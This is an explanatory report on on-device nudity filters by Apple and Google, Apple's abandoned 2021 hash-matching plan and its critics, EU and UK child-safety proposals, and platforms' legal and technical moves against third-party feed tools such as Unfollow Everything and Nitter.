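Communication Safety, the version for children, covers the same places but is on by default for everyone under 18. Parents can turn it off in Screen Time, Apple's parental controls. When a child receives a nude picture or tries to send one, the phone blurs it, gives a warning and suggests messaging a trusted adult. In an early version that MacRumors described, the warning said the picture showed "body parts that are usually covered by underwear or bathing suits". A teenager can dismiss the warnings and continue.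 If the family has set a Screen Time passcode, a child under 13 can't open the picture until a parent enters the passcode. In iOS 27, the parent can use a slider to uncover part of the picture before deciding.

Apple receives no notice when either filter detects nudity. The user or the child can report nudity received through iMessage or a FaceTime video call, and the phone then sends the picture to Apple, which may pass it to the police and act against the sender's account.

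Apple does not list the camera or the web browser among the places Communication Safety covers. Apple supplies a tool that lets other companies' apps check the pictures children send and receive, but each developer decides whether to add it. An iPhone with Communication Safety on may therefore blur a picture in Messages but show the same picture in a social media app.

### Google Messages and the SafetyCore complaints

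Google's Sensitive Content Warnings work only in Google Messages, the company's texting app. They blur nude images and warn people who try to open, send or forward one. BGR's *Google Messages Just Upgraded Its Safety Feature That Detects Explicit Content* (2025) reported that Google began extending the detection to videos in October 2025. The filter is on by default for teenagers and supervised children, while adults have to opt in, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages is rolling out its new warning for explicit images* (2025).

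According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a parent controls the setting for a supervised child, and the child's phone shows a notification when the parent changes it. The child can read why nude images may be harmful, block the sender's number, or continue past the warning. Google says the phone does all the detection and blurring and does not send the images to the company.

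Google Messages relies on a separate component, Android System SafetyCore, to run the classifier. According to Android Authority, Google had announced that the check would run on the device but had not mentioned another app. Users then found SafetyCore on Google Play, where it was described only as a "system service that provides safety features for Android devices". Some people later complained that it had appeared on their phones without notice, and suspected that Google was searching their photos.

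Google replied that SafetyCore does nothing until an app sends it something to classify. According to 9to5Google, it was checking only images sent through Google Messages with the warnings switched on at the time. If so, the fear about photo libraries was mistaken. The complaint about lack of notice was fair, though, and a sentence in the original announcement would have prevented much of the trouble.

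SafetyCore also gives Google a general service that other apps can use. An update could add a new category for it to detect or let another app use it. Google could make such changes to Android without SafetyCore, so the component adds little to Google's power, but it reduces the work involved. Outsiders can check a phone's network traffic for signs that pictures are leaving it, but they would find it harder to determine what a model is trained to recognise.

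### Nobody outside knows how often the filters are wrong

Neither company's help pages give a false positive rate or the share of nude pictures its classifier catches. They also don't give separate results for different skin tones, or for paintings, medical photographs and pictures of breastfeeding. Apple says only that a picture "might" or "appears to" contain sensitive content.

Even a good classifier would make a noticeable number of mistakes. Suppose a teenager receives 2,000 pictures in a year, 10 of them nude, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would blur about 10 nude pictures and 20 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the warnings would be mistaken. The teenager can dismiss a mistaken warning with a few taps, which is tolerable. Mistakes would be much less tolerable if the phone blocked the picture entirely or notified someone else.

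Researchers could measure some of this by running labelled, lawful pictures of adults through Apple's tool for developers. An independent group can't simply assemble a test set of the pictures that matter most to child protection, because possessing nude images of children is a crime in many countries. The public therefore has to rely more on the companies here than it does with a toxicity filter.

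### Apple's 2021 plan to report matches

In August 2021 Apple announced Communication Safety together with a second system, which would use perceptual hashing to look for known images of child sexual abuse. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of a picture that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes or compresses the file, so a computer can recognise a copy without storing the original. Perceptual hashing can't recognise new pictures, which require a machine-learning classifier like the ones that detect nudity.

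Apple's plan had five steps:

1. Child-protection organisations, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, give Apple the hashes of abuse images they have collected.
2. Apple puts an encrypted copy of the list on the phone.
3. Before a photograph goes to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, the phone computes its hash and compares it with the list. The encryption hides the outcome from the phone's owner.
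4. The phone uploads the photograph with an encrypted record of the comparison.
5. When an account reaches a threshold, initially 30 matches, Apple can decrypt the records for the matching pictures. An employee looks at them and reports confirmed abuse to the National Center.

Apple meant the threshold to be a mathematical barrier as well as a company rule. The method, secret sharing, starts from the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves infinitely many possible lines. A more complicated curve needs more points. The phone hides the decryption key *k* in a curve such as

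*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₂₉*x*²⁹,

and each matching photograph gives Apple one point on it. Thirty points determine the curve and therefore *k*. Twenty-nine reveal nothing about *k*.

The threshold of 30 matches makes accidental accusations very unlikely. Suppose the hash wrongly matches one innocent photograph in 10,000, and someone uploads 10,000 photographs. The chance of at least one false match is about 63%, so a threshold of one would be useless. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is far below one in a trillion. Real errors are not fully independent, because people take many nearly identical pictures of the same scene, but a threshold of 30 leaves a wide margin for that.

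It gives weaker protection against someone who deliberately causes false matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, from existing iPhone software and made a picture with the same hash as an unrelated one. An attacker could in principle send someone 30 such pictures. Apple planned to catch them with a second check on its servers, followed by the human review.

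### The objections in *Bugs in our Pockets*

Two months later, fourteen specialists in computer security and cryptography criticized this kind of system, known as client-side scanning, in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). The paper accepts that ad blockers and antivirus programs also examine what is on a device, but says these "act to protect the user", whereas client-side scanning "acts against the user".

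One of their main objections is that a list of hashes, unlike EasyList, doesn't show what it blocks, and the public can't inspect the original pictures. If a government had the hash of a protest poster added, phone owners would have no way to notice. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy keeps such a system limited to abuse images, and that a software update would be enough to extend scanning from pictures to text or voice. They point out that the EU had already included terrorism and organised crime among its reasons for wanting access to encrypted material.

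Another objection is that the system searches everyone. Police usually need grounds to suspect someone before searching their home, but client-side scanning checks the phones of people nobody suspects. For this reason, Abelson and colleagues call it bulk interception and want the law to treat it as wiretapping.

On-device scanning also creates security problems. A company that scans on its own servers can keep its method secret and compare material across millions of accounts. Anyone can study scanning software on a phone, including people who want to evade it or frame somebody. Hostile governments, criminals and even abusive partners might use it for their own purposes.

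Lawfare's *Bugs in Our Pockets* summarises the supporters' reply, which is that people without abuse images have nothing to fear because the scan is local and no information leaves an innocent person's phone. Apple's design revealed less about innocent people than ordinary server scanning, in which the company can look at every picture. Users could also avoid the scan by not using iCloud Photos, but so could a careful offender. Closing this gap would mean scanning photos that never leave the phone, which is what the critics feared most.

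The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a limit counts if the company, or a government with power over it, can later remove that limit. The cryptography kept Apple from seeing people's innocent pictures, but it did not control which images were put on the list.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The journal version of *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) says that Apple had used some of the best people in the field and still not produced a secure and effective design. Communication Safety, announced the same day as the plan, went ahead and has since expanded.

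### A local classifier can serve different people

One of Apple's two systems drew much more opposition than the other because of what happened to its results. The classifier's location can't explain the difference, since both systems inspected pictures on the phone.

| System | Who sets the categories | Who can switch it off | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Sensitive Content Warning | Apple | The user | The user, and Apple if the user reports it |
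| Apple's Communication Safety | Apple | A parent | The child, a parent who is asked for the passcode, and Apple if the child reports it |
| Google's warnings for a supervised child | Google | A parent | The child |
| Apple's 2021 plan | Child-protection organisations and Apple | The user, by not using iCloud Photos | Apple after 30 matches, then the authorities |
| British proposal for nude images | The government, with companies building the classifier | An adult who passes an age check | The person using the phone; the published principles require no report |

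A small change can alter whom a classifier serves. Apple originally intended Communication Safety to notify the parents of younger children, which would have used the same on-device model to report the child's activity. It dropped the notifications after advocacy groups warned that they could endanger children with abusive parents, according to iDrop News' *Sensitive Content Warnings*. The later passcode rule gives parents some control, since a child under 13 has to ask them before opening a flagged picture, but they learn nothing if the child leaves it unopened.

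A local filter can also serve the manufacturer. Chrome's built-in ad filter runs on the user's computer, but it blocks only the ad formats that a coalition co-founded by Google objects to. Apple and Google have a less obvious commercial interest in filtering nudity, although the default filters help them show governments that they are protecting children. The state becomes involved when it decides what the classifier must look for, who may turn it off, or where the result must go. European and British politicians have made different demands on these points.

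### The EU moves away from scanning on the device

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation against child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control, covered end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read such messages, so the draft relied on client-side scanning, which checks them on the device. The European Parliament rejected this, and so did the member states after years of negotiation, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The member states' position of November 2025 also left out compulsory detection orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

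The remaining argument is mostly about voluntary scanning on companies' servers. Temporary rules that allowed it lapsed on April 3, 2026, and the EU restored them until April 3, 2028 (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*). In July, Parliament insisted on excluding messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse online*, 2026). France accepted the text so that reports could resume, but objected to this wording in a statement attached to the vote (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). France also asked the EU not to prejudge the work of an expert group on encryption, so the EU could consider on-device scanning again.

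Negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, but they still disagree about the rest. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises, at least nine countries want companies to be free to look for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sex. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require approval in advance. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported in *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* that a seventh round of talks in December 2026 ended without agreement.

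Supporters of broad scanning argue that hashes find only copies of pictures already identified, while a child who is being abused now may appear only in new ones. Detecting grooming could also stop abuse before any picture exists. Most victims can't report the abuse themselves, and platforms' own searches have historically produced up to 99% of reports, according to the EPP Group, the centre-right group of Parliament's lead negotiator.

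The same group says that as many as 55,000 reports a day went missing after the temporary rules lapsed. That would be about 20 million a year, roughly what the National Center in the United States received from the whole world in 2024, so 55,000 is unlikely to be the typical daily loss for the EU alone. A much smaller loss could still be serious.

The objections concern both rights and errors. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. Detecting new abuse images and grooming also requires a classifier instead of a hash, and abuse is extremely rare among ordinary private messages. Suppose a service carries 100 million pictures a day, 100 of them new abuse images. A classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 1,000 would produce 90 correct alerts and about 100,000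 false ones. Somebody would have to look at the flagged pictures, which would include families' holiday photographs and pictures teenagers had taken of themselves. A stricter threshold would reduce this intrusion but miss more abused children.

Parliament's version fits this arithmetic better because a judge's approval limits the search to suspects, among whom abuse images are much more common. However, it can't find an abuser whom nobody suspects.

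### Britain asks the phone to block, not report

On June 8, 2026, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children sending nude images and said the government would otherwise change the law (South China Morning Post, *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months*, 2026). The threat included fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for technology executives (Stanciuc, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, 2026).

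Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament in September that the companies had made "significant commitments" but had not gone far enough. She promised a law as soon as possible, without giving a date, and offered to reconsider if companies acted first (Nandy, 2026, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). She credited Apple with already preventing children from receiving or sharing nude images on iMessage and FaceTime, but Apple's help page describes a weaker protection for teenagers, who can continue after the warnings.

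The planned law would go well beyond the existing filters. Under the three principles in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image anywhere on the device, including in the camera and other companies' apps, the filter must be on by default, and only an adult who has passed a robust age check may bypass it.

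The government's best argument is that blocking nude pictures at the camera would stop sexual extortion before it began, without breaking encryption or reporting anyone to the police. In a typical case, a stranger persuades a child to send one picture and then threatens to publish it. Once the picture has left the phone, no platform can reliably get it back. A warning may not help, because the stranger can tell the child how to get past it. Blocking at the camera would also protect children whose parents never open the settings.

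According to the department, 91% of the abuse reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, recorded in 2024 included images that children had made of themselves, often under pressure. Its service for removing such images received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. It received more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Growing awareness of the service may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

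Opponents can accept all of this and still object to the method. To enforce the rule in every app, the phone would have to examine whatever the camera captures and whatever the apps display, including encrypted messages after the phone has decrypted them. Stanciuc reports that privacy experts therefore regard the plan as on-device scanning. Software with that much access would attract attackers. Adults would have to prove their age before using their own phones for something lawful and private, and some lack suitable documents or don't trust the company that does the checking.

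Abelson and colleagues' warning about expansion also applies here. The published principles require blocking without reporting, which makes the plan far less intrusive than Apple's 2021 system. But once every phone had a classifier that its owner could not switch off, a later government could add another category by law, or require the phone to report repeated attempts. Supporters may reply that Parliament would have to vote publicly on any such change. That safeguard is stronger than a company's promise, but it depends on who wins future elections.

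Errors would also matter more than they do now. A 15-year-old who wanted to photograph a rash for a doctor could not dismiss a mistaken block. If a child took 1,000 ordinary photographs a year, a camera that wrongly blocked one in 1,000 would stop one harmless picture a year. Most families would probably accept that if the filter also prevented a lot of extortion. At one in 100, the child would lose ten pictures a year, and people would start looking for ways around the filter. Before Parliament makes any such classifier compulsory, it should require the companies to let an authorised body test it and publish the error rates. The law should also bar the classifier's result from leaving the phone unless the user chooses to send it.

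## Unfollow Everything and Nitter: how platforms block tools that change what users see

Apple and Google can build a filter into the phone's software. Other developers have to filter someone else's service, and the owner may object. Facebook stopped Unfollow Everything with a lawyer's letter, and X did the same to Nitter and XCancel. X had earlier cut off Block Party by changing the terms and price of access. None of these tools ran entirely on the reader's device, so they are only a partial guide to the risks for a filter that does.

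### Louis Barclay's extension

Facebook lets people unfollow a friend, group or page while staying connected to it. They can still visit the profile, but its posts no longer appear in their feed. Unfollowing everything empties the feed. Facebook makes people unfollow one profile at a time, so a person with 1,000 friends, groups and pages would need about 83 minutes at five seconds each.

Louis Barclay, a programmer in Britain, wrote Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that went through the list automatically. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes it in a blog post, *Zuckerman vs. Meta Platforms*. Barclay called the result "near-miraculous" in a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. He could still look up his favourite friends and groups, and he spent much less time on Facebook.

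The extension had no classifier. It unfollowed everything, and the user could then refollow the people they wanted to hear from. Bouncer hides posts on one screen and leaves the user's account alone, whereas unfollowing changes the account on Facebook's servers. Facebook then sends different posts to every device, including the phone app, which browser extensions can't reach. But Barclay's extension had to send Facebook a long series of automated commands, which gave the company more to object to.

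In July 2021, Facebook (now Meta) sent Barclay a cease-and-desist letter. It also banned him from Facebook for life, and he took the tool down because he feared a lawsuit, according to Fortune (2024). No court considered whether he had broken any law.

### Zuckerman's version and the lawsuit

Zuckerman, who runs the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, planned a successor, Unfollow Everything 2.0, as part of a research study. People would be able to use the tool without joining the study, and those who volunteered would donate limited, anonymised data about their Facebook use. Zuckerman wanted to learn whether people without a newsfeed spent less time on the site, found it less addictive, or came across a wider variety of people.

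The complaint in his lawsuit, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), cites a 2018 estimate by Facebook's head of newsfeed analytics that the average user had about 2,000 stories in their feed each day and scrolled through only the first 200. Facebook's ranking therefore decided which tenth people saw. Someone who used such a tool and then refollowed only enough accounts to produce 200 stories a day could see nearly all of them, and the ranking would matter much less.

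The Knight Institute sued Meta on Zuckerman's behalf on May 1, 2024, in a federal court in California. It asked for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on what the law allows that a person can seek before being sued. Zuckerman mainly wanted the court to declare that Section 230(c)(2)(B), part of a 1996 federal law, protected him from claims for breach of contract and claims under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart. Failing that, he wanted a ruling that the tool broke neither those laws nor Meta's terms of service.

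Meta replied that there was nothing to rule on because the tool did not exist. Techdirt's *Meta Tells Court Section 230 Shouldn’t Empower Users And Third Party Apps* (2024) called this argument weak but warned that it might succeed. On November 22, 2024, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley accepted the argument and dismissed the case without prejudice, so Zuckerman may sue again.

Federal courts in the United States can decide only actual disputes. Zuckerman had pseudocode, an outline of how the program would work, which an outside expert had checked. He expected his engineers to finish the real code within six weeks of a favourable ruling. Corley (2024), in *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, found this too uncertain because nobody yet knew how the tool would technically interact with Facebook. Zuckerman argued that only its basic function mattered. Corley disagreed, writing that "the dispute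 must be about this tool, not a tool", since on Zuckerman's argument the case could be about any extension that automated something on Facebook.

Corley also found that Zuckerman had no sufficient reason to fear a lawsuit. Meta had never contacted him about the tool. Its letter to Barclay and its lawsuits against other extension makers did not count because Zuckerman had no connection with any of them. The legal test requires a dispute between Meta and Zuckerman themselves, even though a threat against an almost identical tool seems like excellent evidence of what Meta would do.

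The decision leaves Zuckerman a fairly clear way to sue again. Corley pointed out that Zuckerman had named no law that would stop him from writing the code. He could finish the extension, keep it private, ask Meta for its position, and sue if Meta threatened him, but he would have to pay engineers for a tool he might never release. Ramya Krishnan, who argued the case, said after the hearing that the Knight First Amendment Institute looked forward to the court considering Section 230 later. The institute's case page, *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, now marks the lawsuit as concluded and lists no filing after the dismissal.

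### What Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects

Section 230 is well known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but EFF counts two more protections in it. One covers a platform's own decisions to remove material. The other, Section 230(c)(2)(B), covers those who give other people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. Chris Cox, the congressman who co-wrote the law, said at the time that new technology would help people "tailor what we see to our own tastes".

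Zuckerman's argument runs as follows:

1. Unfollow Everything 2.0 would give Facebook users a technical means of keeping posts out of their feeds.
2. Users may decide for themselves what is objectionable. The Knight Institute relies here on *Zango v. Kaspersky*, a 2009 appeals court decision, which describes filters for content that "the provider or user considers" obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.
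3. If Meta sued Zuckerman for releasing the tool, it would be trying to hold him liable for supplying that means, whether it called the wrong a broken contract or unauthorised access to a computer.
4. Section 230(c)(2)(B) rules out such liability, so all of these claims would fail.

Step 2 is doubtful for Unfollow Everything, because the tool would remove posts such as a cousin's holiday photographs, which are not objectionable in the ordinary sense. The Knight Institute answers that many people object to how Facebook sorts the feed or to the time they lose to it, but they are objecting to the feed, not the posts in it. Bouncer fits the law more easily because its users name what they don't want to see. A tool that only moved good posts up the feed would fit less well because it doesn't restrict access to anything.

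Meta could dispute step 3 by saying that it objects to the automated commands sent to its servers, not to users' filtering. The court never ruled on this question. The argument would be a serious one against Unfollow Everything, but it would not work well against a filter that sends no commands.

In *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects more broadly that the lawsuit tries to use a legal defence as grounds for suing. He thinks its success would in effect give outside software a right of access to Facebook and override old legal rules that Section 230 normally leaves alone, such as the one against interfering with other people's property.

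But Zuckerman asked only for protection from liability, which is narrower than a right of access. As Techdirt's *Judge To Zuckerman* explains, Meta could still have tried to break or block the extension by technical means. It would only have lost the power to threaten the developer with a lawsuit. A developer with this protection would be in roughly the same position as the maker of an ad blocker, who is free to offer the tool but has to keep repairing it.

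### A defence that may come too late

On August 10, 2026, a federal appeals court ruling in a case unrelated to filters made Section 230 somewhat less useful to anyone who can't afford a trial. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of encouraging addictive behaviour on Facebook and Instagram and of failing to protect young users. When a judge allowed many of the claims to proceed, Meta appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to be sued over them at all.

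The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Section 230 "provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", so a company that loses an early ruling on it must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. The judges acknowledged that their court had sometimes written of immunity "from suit", including in *Zango*, the decision Zuckerman relied on. They held that this wording was not binding because the court had never considered the question.

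The appeal concerned a platform's liability for other people's posts, so applying the ruling to the makers of filters is an inference. But the judges described Section 230 as a whole, and their reasoning seems to apply equally to Section 230(c)(2)(B). A judge could still dismiss a lawsuit by Meta against a developer at the start if the defence was obvious. If the judge wanted to know more about how the tool worked, the developer would probably have to exchange evidence with Meta, and perhaps go through a trial, before appealing. An earlier appeal needs the trial judge's permission, which Meta had sought and failed to get.

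Meta can afford years of litigation, but the developer of a free extension usually can't. Suppose a full defence costs $500,000 and the developer has a 95% chance of winning. The developer must still find the money, because each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. A platform can therefore use a letter to end a tool that the law protects. Barclay gave up his extension after receiving such a letter in 2021, when the court's looser wording still stood.

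Section 230 also has gaps. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, it has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, so it would not block an American version of Axel Springer's copyright claim against Adblock Plus. Just Security's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* says it is unclear whether middleware providers qualify for Section 230 at all. It suggests that Congress may need to exempt them from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and from a copyright provision that bans circumventing digital access controls.

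### Block Party and the price of permission

A developer can avoid much of this legal uncertainty by using a platform's official API with its permission. Block Party, the filter for suspect Twitter mentions, did this.

Masnick (2026) recounts in *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel* that Twitter welcomed outside software in its early years, then restricted it under commercial pressure. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it banned outside apps for reading Twitter and charged very high prices for API access. Just Security reports that the new terms and costs effectively shut down many services built on the platform. Block Party's filter for Twitter was one of them.

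X could stop Block Party without accusing it of anything, because a company that opens its API can usually close it or charge more, and a filter that depends on the API has no other way to get the posts. Section 230(c)(2)(B) would not have helped, because it protects developers from lawsuits but does not require platforms to supply data.

### Nitter and XCancel

Nitter was an open-source program for reading public posts on X without logging in. A developer who uses the name zedeus started it in 2019. It got its data without an official API account, and anyone could run a copy, known as an instance. XCancel was the best-known site built on the same code.

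To read a post through Nitter, a person replaced "x.com" in its web address with "nitter.net" or "xcancel.com". The Nitter server fetched the post from X, removed the advertisements, tracking cookies and JavaScript, and sent the reader a plain page. The request to X came from the server, so X could not track the reader. According to The Next Web's *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters*, Nitter had no home feed and no way to log in or post.

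Nitter therefore changed what people saw on X, but it did not classify posts, and it ran on the instance operator's server. Many forums that had banned links to X allowed links to Nitter or XCancel. Masnick reports that journalists and researchers also relied on the two sites, and that many Wikipedia citations pointed to Nitter.

X first tried technical measures. In February 2024 it closed several of the routes by which Nitter reached posts, including a feature for guest accounts, and the main site stopped working. Operators got around this by attaching their instances to real X accounts, and Nitter relaunched in 2025. In 2026 X turned to its lawyers:

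- On August 24 X sent letters demanding that Nitter instances and the project's code come down permanently. It gave Nitter until 5 p.m. the next day. Nitter's main site and XCancel both went offline.
- In early September Nitter announced that it would continue "following legal advice", as It's FOSS's *Elom Musk's X Tried to Kill Nitter* reported. XCancel also resumed for a short time.
- On September 8 X sent Nitter another letter with the same demands.
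- By September 14 XCancel had suspended its service again. Its notice, which Gruber (2026), in *XCancel Shuts Down Again*, quotes, blamed "a new development in the ongoing legal proceedings" and gave no details.
- On October 10 zedeus (2026) wrote that the promises of legal representation behind the September announcement had turned out to be untrue. Nitter had no lawyer, and zedeus asked for money and legal help.

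In one of the letters, which TechCrunch saw, X accused Nitter of circumventing its API, scraping its data (collecting it automatically), and using X accounts and session tokens against its rules. A session token is data that keeps a browser logged in. The claim about accounts and tokens is plausible, since operators had needed real accounts since 2024. X's lawyers cited a Texas law against harmful access to computers and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law.

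The developers have not answered these accusations in public. Both said in August that they were seeking legal advice and would not discuss details. Others have defended them, including Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board and considers X's legal theories baseless. He acknowledges, though, that courts have accepted similar ones, as in Facebook's case against Power Ventures, a start-up that let people manage several social networks in one place. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that Power Ventures broke the federal anti-hacking law by continuing to use Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though its users had given it permission. In July 2026, however, an American court dismissed Google's scraping claim against SerpApi, a company that collects search results.

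Section 230(c)(2)(B) would probably give Nitter little protection, because Nitter mainly delivered posts, and only its removal of advertisements and trackers resembles filtering. Section 230 would not cover the trademark claim either way.

Open-source code is hard to eliminate. The Next Web cites a report that one popular Nitter instance, hosted in Singapore, stayed up when nearly all the others had gone. Operators outside the United States may have less to fear from American law. X would have to write to each new host. It could also find and suspend the accounts that the instances use, which costs much less than a lawsuit.

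Gruber recommends two browser extensions, Litterbox for Safari and Post Peek for Chrome, to people who want to read linked posts without visiting X. Because the extensions run in the browser, X has no obvious server to shut down, but it could still send their developers cease-and-desist letters.

### Which blocks reach a local filter

A purely local filter, such as Bouncer in its on-device mode, works only with posts that X has already delivered to a logged-in user, so several of the methods that stopped the other tools would not affect it.

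| Method of blocking | Where platforms used it | Effect on a purely local filter |
|---|---|---|
| Charging for the API or closing it | Block Party | None, because the filter does not use the API |
| Ending access without an account | Nitter in 2024 | None for a reader who logs in |
| Changing the page's code | X's layout changes, which force Bouncer to update | The filter fails until its maker repairs it |
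| Enforcing terms of service with account bans | Barclay's lifetime ban | The platform can ban the developer, and can ban users if it detects the filter |
| Sending legal letters or suing | Barclay, Nitter and XCancel | The developer may stop offering the filter, but installed copies still run |

X would need some effort to detect a local filter, because hiding a post on the screen sends nothing to X. Unfollow Everything, by contrast, sent Facebook a burst of commands faster than a person could type them. X could add code that checks whether posts have disappeared from the page, as some websites check for missing ads to detect ad blockers. X would lose some of its audience if it banned everyone it caught, so it would be more likely to break the filter than to punish the people using it.

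A platform could block a filter most effectively by combining a legal letter with a change to the page. If the developer stops work after the letter, every installed copy keeps running until the next layout change, and then they all fail. The language model on the user's laptop would still work, but it would have no posts to classify. Publishing the filter's code helps, because a volunteer in another country can repair it. A filter could also recognise posts by their appearance on the screen, which would survive many changes to the page's code but would need more computing power.

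The developer also needs the browser maker's continued permission, as uBlock Origin's removal from Chrome showed.

### Do the platforms' reasons apply to local filters?

Privacy is the most defensible reason for platforms to block outside software. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, improperly obtained Facebook users' data to build profiles of American voters, and Just Security says the scandal helped push Meta towards closing its systems. Privacy is a strong reason for caution about any tool that copies friends' posts to a company's server, including Bouncer in its default hosted mode and older kinds of middleware, but it gives platforms little reason to block a filter that keeps every post on the computer that received it.

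Meta or X can't easily tell the two apart from outside, though. An extension with permission to read the page can begin sending data elsewhere after an update. Platforms could reasonably ask for published code and an independent check of the extension's network traffic. The developer of a filter that really runs locally should be able to provide both.

The objection to scraping is more about scale. Nitter's servers requested posts from X for anyone who asked. A local filter processes only the posts X sends to one user, and can delete each one after classifying it. But thousands of extensions reporting to one server can collect a large number of posts, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed. The platforms' worry is therefore fair mainly when an extension sends posts to a server.

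Security concerns are harder to dismiss. An extension works inside a page where the user has already logged in, so a malicious one might read private messages or post in the user's name, even if its classifier runs locally. Automated commands are another problem, because a platform trying to stop fake accounts has good reason to be suspicious of hundreds of identical actions in a few minutes. Facebook could have raised this objection to Unfollow Everything, though it could also have solved the problem by offering its own button for unfollowing everyone. A filter that only hides posts issues no commands and carries the same security risk as any ad blocker or grammar checker with permission to read the page.

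Advertising revenue is the only reason that fully applies to a local filter, because a hidden post doesn't hold the user's attention, whether it was hidden by their own laptop or by a server. According to the Knight Institute's complaint, Meta earned over $134 billion in 2023, close to 98% of it from advertisements, and its own studies showed that people logged in less often and spent less time on the site when it turned off feed ranking. The field experiment on hiding toxic posts also suggested that changing what users see can reduce their engagement.

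A single tool does not threaten income on this scale. Facebook had nearly 3 billion users, and Meta's revenue, including Instagram's, came to about $45 a year for each of them. If 10,000 people installed an extension and saw no more advertisements, Meta would lose about $450,000 a year, or roughly $3 of every million in revenue. A platform that pursues a tool of that size is more likely to be worried about the example it sets, or about one of the other three concerns.

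*Twitter Shuts Down Nitter* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a less charitable explanation from the writer Nick Heer. Heer points out that X and Meta collect data from the rest of the web on an enormous scale but won't tolerate individuals doing the same to them, because their value comes from dictating how people use their services. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't settle whether Nitter broke the law, but it does fit the treatment of Barclay, whose extension pressed a button that Facebook already offered to everyone.

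Platforms have a weaker commercial objection to a filter that only reorders posts and leaves advertisements in place, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggested. Meta and X could allow extensions that keep posts on the device, take no actions on the user's account and leave advertisements alone, and still protect most of their legitimate interests. Unfollow Everything and Nitter would not qualify under such a rule, but a local version of Bouncer could.

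## Laws that would make platforms accept outside filters

X and Meta could shut out Nitter, Block Party and Unfollow Everything because no law required them to let such tools in. An interoperability mandate would require platforms to let outside software connect to them. Missouri proposed a broad mandate in 2025, and the European Commission proposed a narrower one for parents in September 2026. Two other measures are meant to give users more control but do less for filters. Utah's Digital Choice Act helps people take their data to another network, and an Australian bill would make platforms let users turn off their ranking systems.

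| Measure | What platforms would have to do | Who could use it | Could an outside filter connect? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri's proposed rule | Let users replace the platform's moderation with an outside company's | Missouri users of the largest platforms | Yes | Withdrawn in September 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Let guardians use other companies' tools on very large platforms | Parents and other guardians | Yes, if it is a tool for guardians | Proposed on September 17, 2026 |
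| Utah's Digital Choice Act | Let users move their data and share it between services | Utah users | It could receive the user's data, but platforms need not let it change the feed | Enacted in March 2025, to start on July 1, 2026 |
| Australia's bill | Offer a feed without algorithmic ranking | All users in Australia | No | Before the Senate in November 2026 |

### Missouri's choice of moderators

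Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, announced the rule in May 2025. Under it, a very large platform would have broken state consumer law unless it let users choose someone else to moderate what they saw. "Moderation" included selecting and promoting posts as well as suppressing them, so an outside company could have taken over a user's whole feed. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Proposed Rules*, each platform would have had to:

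- show users a choice screen when they opened an account and at least every six months afterwards, with no option selected in advance
- give the chosen moderator "interoperable access to data on the platform"
- show users any post that their chosen moderator allowed, with some exceptions
- demand no more security from outside moderators than was necessary.

Under the third duty, Missouri would have let outside moderators show their own users posts that the platform had deleted, which a user-side filter can't do.

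The exceptions let platforms keep removing sexually explicit material, incitement to crime, certain threats, unlawful posts and anything a child-protection group had asked them to take down. They did not mention home addresses, which are often lawful to publish. If a user's moderator allowed posts containing them, the platform might have had to show those posts to that user, even if the person living at the address objected.

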